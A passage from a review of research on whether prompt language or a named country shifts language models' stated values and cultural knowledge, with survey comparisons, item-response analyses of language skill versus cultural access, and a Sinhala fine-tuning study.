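| China, Mandarin | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| South Korea, Korean | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Russia, Russian | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Germany, German | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
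| Average | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

On average, the language alone lowered the score by 0.32 points and the label alone lowered it by 0.53. The two together lowered it by 0.50, so the language again added nothing to the label's effect.

The effect of language is small except for Hindi. Hindi probably has the least web text of the eight languages, yet its raw shift of 1.08 points is by far the largest and nearly equals the effect of naming India. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but Hindi is only one language, and machine translation may have contributed to its shift.

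The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. With the label held constant, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4 showed no significant effect, but its estimate of 0.09 points towards individualism (p = 0.097) is not far from Gemini's. Neither Claude's nor Gemini's result would remain significant after the usual correction for three tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0167, although Claude's would only just miss it. The difference in direction could therefore be partly due to chance.

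The comparisons with unlabelled English are weaker still, because that baseline consists of only ten replies from each model, all of which the judges scored as advice to an American. The judges always saw the person's country, so they might have scored the same advice differently for an Indian. Nigeria provides a rough check, because its local-language prompts were in English. Without a label, they were identical to the American prompts, and only the country that the judges saw was different. The scores averaged 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, so knowing the country made little difference to the judges' scores in this case.

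The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, so either judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. The set included no low-resource languages.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests how much naming a society in the prompt can elicit from a model, across a far wider range of societies. In its survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as singing or kissing, in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average ratings from an English prompt that named the society. These estimates are forecasts rather than stated values, so they show what a model can predict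 about a society when asked directly.

The models underestimated the differences between societies. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was, on average, 43% to 49% of the survey's. Their estimates also correlated only weakly with the survey means across societies, at 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia.

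Errors were larger for less developed societies, where many people speak languages with little digital text. But most of this trend disappeared when the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios.

The researchers repeated part of the task for 16 of the societies in the language of the original survey, still naming the society. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the estimates as a percentage of the survey's standard deviation.

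| Model | Spread, English | Spread, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Here, using a country's language as well as its name widened the spread between countries, but a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. A model might use the rating scale differently in Turkish and in German, which would make Turkey and Germany look different regardless of their norms. Eriksson and colleagues therefore had each model rate four societies (Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey) in each of the four societies' survey languages.

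GPT-5.4's spread was 36% when it rated all four societies in English and 75% when it rated each in its own language. When it rated all four in one of the other languages, the spread again averaged 36%, so the increase came entirely from giving each society a different language. If some of the increase reflected knowledge that only a society's own language evokes, the estimated differences should have tracked the surveyed ones more closely. This match did not improve by more than about one standard error in any model. Claude's did not improve at all, although its spread nearly doubled, from 41% to 80%.

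When several countries share a language, the language of a prompt can't show which country is meant. Naming the country did not help with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the surveyed differences between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

### Information and instructions

A country label in a prompt can indicate where the user is from or whose answer the model should give. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests these two uses separately. It uses three kinds of label and an unlabelled prompt for 13 language-country pairs, and measures how far each answer shifts from the model's unlabelled English answer and how much closer it is to the local population's answers than the English answer was. Both measures use a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the last column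 means the answer moved away from the population's. The table gives the range over four models.

| Prompt | Size of shift | Movement towards the population |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.105 to 0.137 | −0.034 to 0.012 |
| The user says where they are from | 0.150 to 0.169 | −0.007 to 0.038 |
| The model must answer as if from the country | 0.192 to 0.216 | 0.019 to 0.059 |
| The model must predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.209 to 0.261 | 0.019 to 0.075 |

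Without a label, three of the four models moved away from the local population. The reported shifts may be slightly too small because three of the 13 pairs use English, where the unlabelled prompt is the baseline and the shift should be zero. If the averages include these pairs, GPT-5.4's average shift across the other ten is about 0.18 instead of 0.137. The researchers also took only one answer per prompt, so part of every shift is noise.

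A user who says "I am from India" and a user who asks for a prediction of an Indian's answer both tell the model the country. But GPT-5.4's answers moved only 0.007 towards the local population with the first kind of prompt and 0.073 with the second, so most of the effect came from the instruction to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved almost as far with the first kind (0.018) as with the second (0.019).

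The instruction complicates the comparison between naming the country and changing the prompt's language. A model asked for its opinion in Swahili may answer much as it does in English because the prompt doesn't ask what Swahili speakers think. A fairer test would compare an English prompt that names the country with a Swahili prompt that asks how most speakers of the language would answer, without naming a country.

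GPT-5.4's gain of 0.073 is about a fifth of the original distance of 0.343, but that fraction understates the model's success because the measure compares a single answer with the whole distribution of human answers. Even a perfect forecast leaves some distance. If half of a population chose one end of the scale and half the other, any answer would be 0.5 away.

The researchers wrote the labels in the language of each pair, so their results do not show whether an English label would have worked as well. They also tested three models that specialise in one language. Jais, an Arabic-centred model with 8 billion parameters, moved 0.022 away from the Arabic-speaking populations when it had to predict their answers, while the four general models moved between 0.036 and 0.121 towards them. Jais's small size may be the reason, but its focus on Arabic was evidently not enough to make it better at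 predicting what people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco value.

### Whether a label evokes a stereotype

Naming a country in the prompt might evoke what outsiders write about it instead of what its people value. Kharchenko and colleagues raised this possibility by suggesting that models may represent other cultures through English. Some of the replies that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn collected were caricatures. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama 3.1 began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

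The subjects where labels work best also suggest that models rely on differences people often write about. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, labels helped most with religion and gender roles and least with trust in institutions. They also helped more for Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain, Canada and the United States.

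Well-known differences between countries can be real, though. Jordanians are more religious than Americans, and a model that shifts its answers accordingly is right, wherever it learned this. The objection matters most where a country's popular image disagrees with the survey results.

The survey benchmark in Jeripity Venkata's study puts Japan at 4.07 on the individualism scale and the United States at 3.52, so naming Japan in the prompt should have made the advice more individualist. Instead, it lowered the score from 4.23 to 3.50, a directed shift of (3.50 − 4.23)/(4.07 − 3.52), or about −1.3. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models reflect an outdated image of Japan as a traditional, group-minded society.

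Two problems cast doubt on this benchmark. It treats item Q45 of the World Values Survey as a question about divorce and Q75 as one about gender, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* classes Q45 under traditional authority and Q75 under trust in institutions. The benchmark also gives Japan exactly 5.00 on two of its five items. Its explanation is that 5.00 is the end of the response scale, but a national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer.

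The models probably have a stereotype of Japan, though the size of the error is uncertain. Hofstede's individualism scores are better support for this conclusion. They are almost the same for Japan and the United States, yet naming Japan in the prompt moved the advice exactly as far towards collectivism as naming China did.

The Japanese language evoked the stereotype even without the country's name. The unlabeled advice in Japanese scored 3.90, which is also a move in the wrong direction. A large label effect therefore does not show that a model's picture of a culture is accurate.

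### What this means for the four explanations

In the languages studied so far, a complete lack of information about a culture cannot explain a small value shift. Models have learned something about many countries, though it is often limited or distorted, and naming the country in the prompt brings it out more reliably than using the country's language. Poor comprehension of these languages is also unlikely to be the main cause, because naming the country worked about as well in them as in English, and in some tests better.

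The results make most sense if models learn about other cultures largely from text about them, much of it in English, and connect that knowledge only loosely with the languages spoken in those cultures. The connection could be loose because there is too little text in a language, or because the text contains few local attitudes. A strong English pivot would produce the same results, so all three explanations remain possible.

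A fifth possible explanation is that alignment training keeps a model's answers similar in every language, even when the model knows how the surveyed populations differ. A developer may not want a model to guess a user's values from their language, since Arabic speakers, for example, differ widely among themselves.

None of these studies shows whether value shifts are smallest in low-resource languages. The only clearly low-resource language they include is Kinyarwanda, which Eriksson and colleagues used in their prompts about Rwanda, but they report only averages over 16 societies. Naming a country may also shift a model's answers less when there is little English text about that country, so the language and the name could both have small effects. Eriksson and colleagues plan to release their data, which include estimates for Rwanda in both languages. Comparing each set with the Rwandan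 survey ratings would show whether naming the country works as well in Kinyarwanda as in English.

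## Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

When a model wrongly answers a Nepali question about a Nepali festival, the cause may be poor Nepali comprehension or missing knowledge of the festival. Likewise, when a model gives similar answers to questions about values in Nepali and English, it may process Nepali poorly or have learned little about what Nepalis value. Factual questions make these causes easier to separate because their answers, unlike opinions, can be scored as right or wrong.

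### Two kinds of question in two languages

To tell the causes apart, a researcher needs a second set of questions that require no local knowledge, such as questions in arithmetic, and must ask both sets in both languages. The following accuracies are invented:

| Model | Neutral, English | Neutral, Nepali | Cultural, English | Cultural, Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Nepali badly | 80% | 50% | 70% | 45% |
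| Lacks the knowledge | 80% | 78% | 35% | 34% |
| Reads Nepali badly, but reaches the knowledge more easily in Nepali | 80% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The first model scores lower in Nepali on both neutral and cultural questions. The second reads both languages well but answers questions about Nepali culture poorly in both. The third scores 30 points lower in Nepali on neutral questions but the same in both languages on cultural ones, so something about asking in Nepali must be compensating for its weaker reading.

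Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used this design with 79 models and 13 languages. (They are not the group that compared English and Swahili sentence completions.) Their neutral questions were 2,058 items from Global-MMLU, a translated collection of multiple-choice questions. The cultural questions, 73 to 1,000 per language, came from exams and other local sources. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English, and native speakers removed poor translations and questions that didn't depend on local knowledge.

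### The item-response model

Differences between percentages are hard to compare across two sets of questions. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 50% to 40% raises it by a fifth. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an item-response model, which gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ*:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

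A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty is right half the time. Each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. A question has the same difficulty in both languages, so difficulty cancels out of the difference between the two abilities. That difference is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. On this scale, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% is 0.81, and a fall from 50% to 40% is 0.41.

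The researchers then calculated three gaps:

skill gap = *θ*(neutral, local language) − *θ*(neutral, English)

performance gap = *θ*(cultural, local language) − *θ*(cultural, English)

access gap = performance gap − skill gap

The skill gap is how much worse a model handles the language in general. Subtracting it from the performance gap should leave the advantage, if any, of asking about a culture in its own language. The access gap compares two ways of drawing on a model's knowledge and doesn't measure how much the model knows.

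| Level | Languages | Skill gap | Performance gap | Access gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The levels are based on Joshi and colleagues' classes but don't match them exactly. Japanese, for example, is level 4 here but class 5 in the original scheme.

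At the lowest level, the subtraction is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model gets a neutral question right 70% of the time in English (0.85 in log-odds), a skill gap of −1.22 lowers this to −0.37, or 41%. A cultural question with the same English accuracy falls only to 64% in Telugu or Nepali. If poor reading were the only cause, it would also have fallen to 41%. At the highest level, the neutral question falls to 58% and the cultural one rises to 74%.

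Language skill improves with resource level, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 languages. The access gap's correlation with resource level is −0.30, which is too weak to establish a trend, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.30. The access gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Taken at face value, this means that asking in the local language helps a model find local knowledge even when little text exists in that language, but on cultural questions the model's weaker reading of the language hides the benefit.

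The access gap also varied with the model's developer. In Chinese, it averaged 1.44 for six models from Chinese developers and 0.74 for the others. In Arabic, it was 1.25 for two models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for the others. Developers in these countries may have used more or better local text than the language's share of the web would suggest.

### Guessing and translation

A model with no knowledge of Nepal can also have a large access gap. On questions with four options, it guesses right about 25% of the time in either language, so its performance gap is zero. If its skill gap is −1.22, its access gap is 1.22. The item-response model doesn't account for guessing, because its predicted chance of a right answer approaches zero as a question gets harder.

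Zhang and colleagues kept only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions, which rules out this extreme case but not milder ones. Suppose a model understands 60% of questions in Nepali and guesses on the rest, as in the mixture model for default answers. Its English accuracy is 80% on neutral questions and 50% on cultural ones:

| | English | Nepali | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
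| Neutral | 80% | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 25% = 58% | −1.063 |
| Cultural | 50% | 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40% | −0.405 |

The access gap is 0.658, even though this model can't access its knowledge more easily in Nepali. The false gap arises because the cultural questions are harder for the model than the neutral ones in English. If they were easier, the error would be in the opposite direction.

Guessing can shrink a negative performance gap but can't make it positive. The best evidence for a local-language advantage therefore comes from cases where models did better on cultural questions in the local language without any subtraction. On average, they did so in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42). GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better in the local language in most cases. In Telugu and Nepali, the average performance gap was negative, so the evidence depends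 on the subtraction and is much weaker.

The direction of translation could also inflate the access gap. The neutral questions were translated from English, whereas the cultural ones were translated into it. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers scores on neutral questions in the local language and on cultural questions in English, and both effects widen the gap. Native speakers found no serious translation errors in the Telugu questions but found them in 7% of the Nepali ones, which the researchers removed. But even an accurate translation may replace a familiar local name with an English spelling that the model has rarely seen. A model may also have seen some of the original questions during training. A control set of neutral questions originally written in Nepali, such as school chemistry questions, would show how much of the gap comes from translation.

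The 35% cutoff also removes the models with the worst reading comprehension, so the true skill gap for low-resource languages is probably larger. Most languages have virtually no digital text, so Telugu and Nepali are far from the bottom of the resource range. The comparison at the lowest level uses only 129 cultural questions in Telugu and 230 in Nepali.

### Everyday facts in seven languages

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, also found an advantage for the local language, using open questions, which are harder to answer correctly by guessing. They inserted country names into question templates about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool. For example, they asked eight models about China and the United States, each in both Chinese and English.

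The models scored 8.8 points higher on average in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia. The advantage disappeared in Persian (−0.95 points), which Ying and colleagues attribute to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no Persian training text. The models did best in English on questions about the United States. A general difference in reading skill can't explain this pattern, because it would favour the same language whichever country the question was about.

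Sundanese, from West Java in Indonesia, was the lowest-resource language in the set. In the two models that Ying and colleagues examined most closely, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, asking in Sundanese gave no advantage on questions about West Java. This result fits the idea that the benefit fades as text becomes scarcer better than it fits the access gaps in Telugu and Nepali. However, in the main comparison, the Sundanese questions came with the same Indonesian instruction as the Indonesian questions, so the results may not show what the models can do with a prompt entirely in Sundanese.

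Ying and colleagues also looked for a cause inside these two models. In each layer, they recorded the five most active neurons (individual numbers among the layer's activations) as the model answered a question, and calculated what share were active in the local language but not in English. Where the local language gave better answers, this share was usually higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States. Spanish was an exception. The finding suggests that the matching language gives a model access to information that English does not. But it is a correlation. To show that these neurons cause the advantage, researchers would need to switch them off and check whether it disappears.

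Models also tended to answer questions about the United States better, whatever the language. When asked in Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on questions about the United States than on those about Spain. Llama 3 8B scored 74.5 on the United States and 58.9 on Spain. A model's answers about a culture can therefore improve when it is asked in the local language and still be worse than its answers about the United States.

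### Advice without a country

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and Ying and colleagues named the country in their cultural questions, but Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, removed anything that pointed to a culture from their prompts. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real conversations with chatbots. Five open models answered each request ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese. Another model, Command A, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

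The answers were consistently worse in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili than in the other three languages. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the difference probably lies in the answers themselves.

They then translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. For most answers, the assigned culture matched the original language. The Swahili result is most relevant here because it suggests that a prompt in a clearly low-resource language can evoke some local context without a country label.

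But an answer can reflect local context without reflecting local values. If someone asks how to raise money for a shop, an answer in Swahili might mention a village savings group where the English answer mentions a bank loan, but both might advise the person to put their own ambitions before their family's wishes. The classifier would detect a cultural difference even though the values were the same. Each of the six categories also corresponded to one of the six languages, so the classifier could have identified the right category from a single local detail or an awkward phrase left by the translation.

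In a further test, Qwen3-14B answered more than 750 questions about the cultures of 29 regions in all six languages. Its accuracy varied far more between languages than it did when Jain and Chopra added random strings of characters to the questions. This suggests that the variation isn't just noise from small changes to the prompt, but it doesn't separate language skill from cultural knowledge. Adding random characters doesn't test how poorly the model reads Swahili, and there were no culturally neutral questions to measure that.

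### Whether better language skill brings closer values

If a model fails to express the values of a language's speakers because it reads the language poorly, its answers should move closer to theirs as its language skill improves. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They compared models of different sizes or generations within Google's Gemma, AI2's OLMo and OpenAI's turbo families.

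In the Gemma family, models with better language skills agreed more closely with the survey in all four languages, but the relationship was inconsistent in the other two families. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that closer agreement with local values takes dedicated work beyond improving language skill. That is reasonable for these four languages, but none of them is low-resource. A model that already understands Danish well has little to gain from better comprehension, while one that barely understands Burmese may need it before anything else can help.

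Models adapted to one language show a similar separation between skill and knowledge. Zhang and colleagues compared five such models with general models in the same language. All five had a smaller skill gap than the general models, and all five did better on cultural questions in their own language than in English. But the access gap was larger only in the two Greek models and the Polish one, by 0.32 to 0.44. In the Persian and Arabic models, it was 0.16 smaller. Additional training in a language seems to improve reading more reliably than it improves access to local knowledge.

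### Fine-tuning on Sri Lankan values

An intervention that changes one thing at a time can provide stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models. In *LKValues* (July 2026), Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues fine-tuned models on material about Sri Lankan values in English and Sinhala, the country's most widely spoken language. They first surveyed 205 people online and drew up a list of 40 values that most respondents endorsed.

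GPT-5 Mini then turned English-language Sri Lankan news articles into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the values. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions. The training set contained 120,000 examples in each language, plus 50,000 general Sinhala instructions unrelated to the values.

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 questions. They adapted 491 from SinhalaMMLU, a collection of Sri Lankan exam questions, and Gemini 3 Pro generated the other 509, which people then checked. Each question has two statements, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

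| Model and method | English | Sinhala | Invalid replies, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters | 72.9 → 92.5 | 49.1 → 80.1 | 18.2 → 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 72.9 → 73.9 | 49.1 → 84.1 | 18.2 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 72.6 → 73.6 | 56.3 → 73.5 | 13.75 → 1.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 81.3 → 73.0 | 65.5 → 40.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The gap between English and Sinhala narrowed from 23.8 points to 12.4 in the fully fine-tuned Qwen model and almost vanished in the 9B model. Aya Expanse got worse in both languages, especially Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it needed different training settings, and that training it to write explanations may not have prepared it to choose a label.

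Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. The 9B model's accuracy across all replies rose from 64.5% before training to 73.6% after. If invalid replies counted as wrong, its accuracy on valid replies was 74.8% before and 74.5% after, so its whole gain could have come from giving fewer invalid replies. By the same calculation, the fully fine-tuned 4B model's accuracy on valid replies rose from 74.6% to 86.3%, so that model learned more than the answer format.

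The published results cover only the complete mixture, so it is unclear whether the general Sinhala instructions improved the model's reading, the scenarios taught it about Sri Lankan values, or both. A better test would be to train separate copies of the model on the general Sinhala instructions, the English scenarios and the Sinhala scenarios. If the general instructions alone closed most of the gap, weak reading would be the likely cause. If the English scenarios alone raised the Sinhala score, that would mean the model had lacked cultural knowledge and could use in Sinhala what it learned in English.

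Many of the questions may also require little local knowledge. In one example, a colleague is spreading false rumours, and the choice is between spreading a similar rumour about him and talking to him privately. Muthugala and colleagues say many of the values are shared across societies. Telling the models to answer as a Sri Lankan or according to universal values made less difference than changing the language. Gemma 4 31B, without any of this training, scored 95.1% in English and 95.5% in Sinhala, which suggests that a strong model can make these judgments equally well in either language.

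The experiment doesn't measure value shifts either. The correct answers are the same in English and Sinhala, so a model that learns them all answers identically in both. Successful training would therefore make its value shift smaller, even if its answers in both languages became more typical of Sri Lanka.

### From facts to stated values

A model probably learns a culture's facts and its attitudes partly from the same text. A Nepali article about a wedding may describe the customs and also imply who ought to choose the bride. If a Nepali prompt makes the customs easier to recall, it could bring out the attitudes too. The advice Jain and Chopra collected is some evidence for this, because the models drew on local context without being asked to.

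But English text competes less with local facts than with local attitudes. English pages contain little about the rituals of a Nepali wedding, and that little seldom contradicts Nepali pages, but they contain a great deal about whether parents should choose a daughter's husband, and much of it conflicts with what many Nepali writers might say. In the formula for scarce text, *d* × *n* / (*n* + *k*), the amount of local text needed to match the carry-over from English, *k*, is therefore small for facts and large for attitudes. The same Nepali corpus could teach a model the rituals but barely change the attitude it expresses toward arranged marriage.

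The questions also differ in purpose, since someone who asks about a Nepali custom wants to know what happens in Nepal, while someone who asks whether divorce is justifiable is not asking what Nepalis think. Alignment training that keeps a model's opinions similar across languages would widen the gap between its answers to the two kinds of question, because such training need not affect the facts the model gives.

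Studies that name the country in the prompt also suggest that language affects factual and value answers differently. Zhang and colleagues named the country in their cultural questions in both languages, so any advantage of the local language was in addition to the effect of naming the country. In most comparisons of value answers, the local language added little once the prompt named the country. The studies used different models, languages and scores, so the contrast is only suggestive.

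Findings about factual knowledge seem to help predict a model's values only when that knowledge is lacking. A model with almost no knowledge of Nepal in either language is unlikely to express Nepali values except by chance, but one with extensive knowledge may or may not express them.

To find out where a model's knowledge stops affecting its answers, researchers could ask about the same subject in two ways, once for the model's own view and once for a prediction of how most Nepalis would answer. Suppose Nepalis rate the justifiability of divorce at 3 on average, and the model's own answer is 8 in English and 7.8 in Nepali. Its predictions would help to distinguish the causes:

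| Prediction in English | Prediction in Nepali | Most likely reason for the small value shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | The model knows the speakers' view but doesn't adopt it when asked for its own |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | It reads Nepali badly, or can't use in Nepali what it learned in English |
| 7.5 | 3.5 | It has the knowledge in Nepali but doesn't adopt the view as its own |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | It lacks the knowledge |

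Asking the model neutral questions in Nepali would separate the two possibilities in the second row. If it answers them well, poor reading of Nepali is not the reason.
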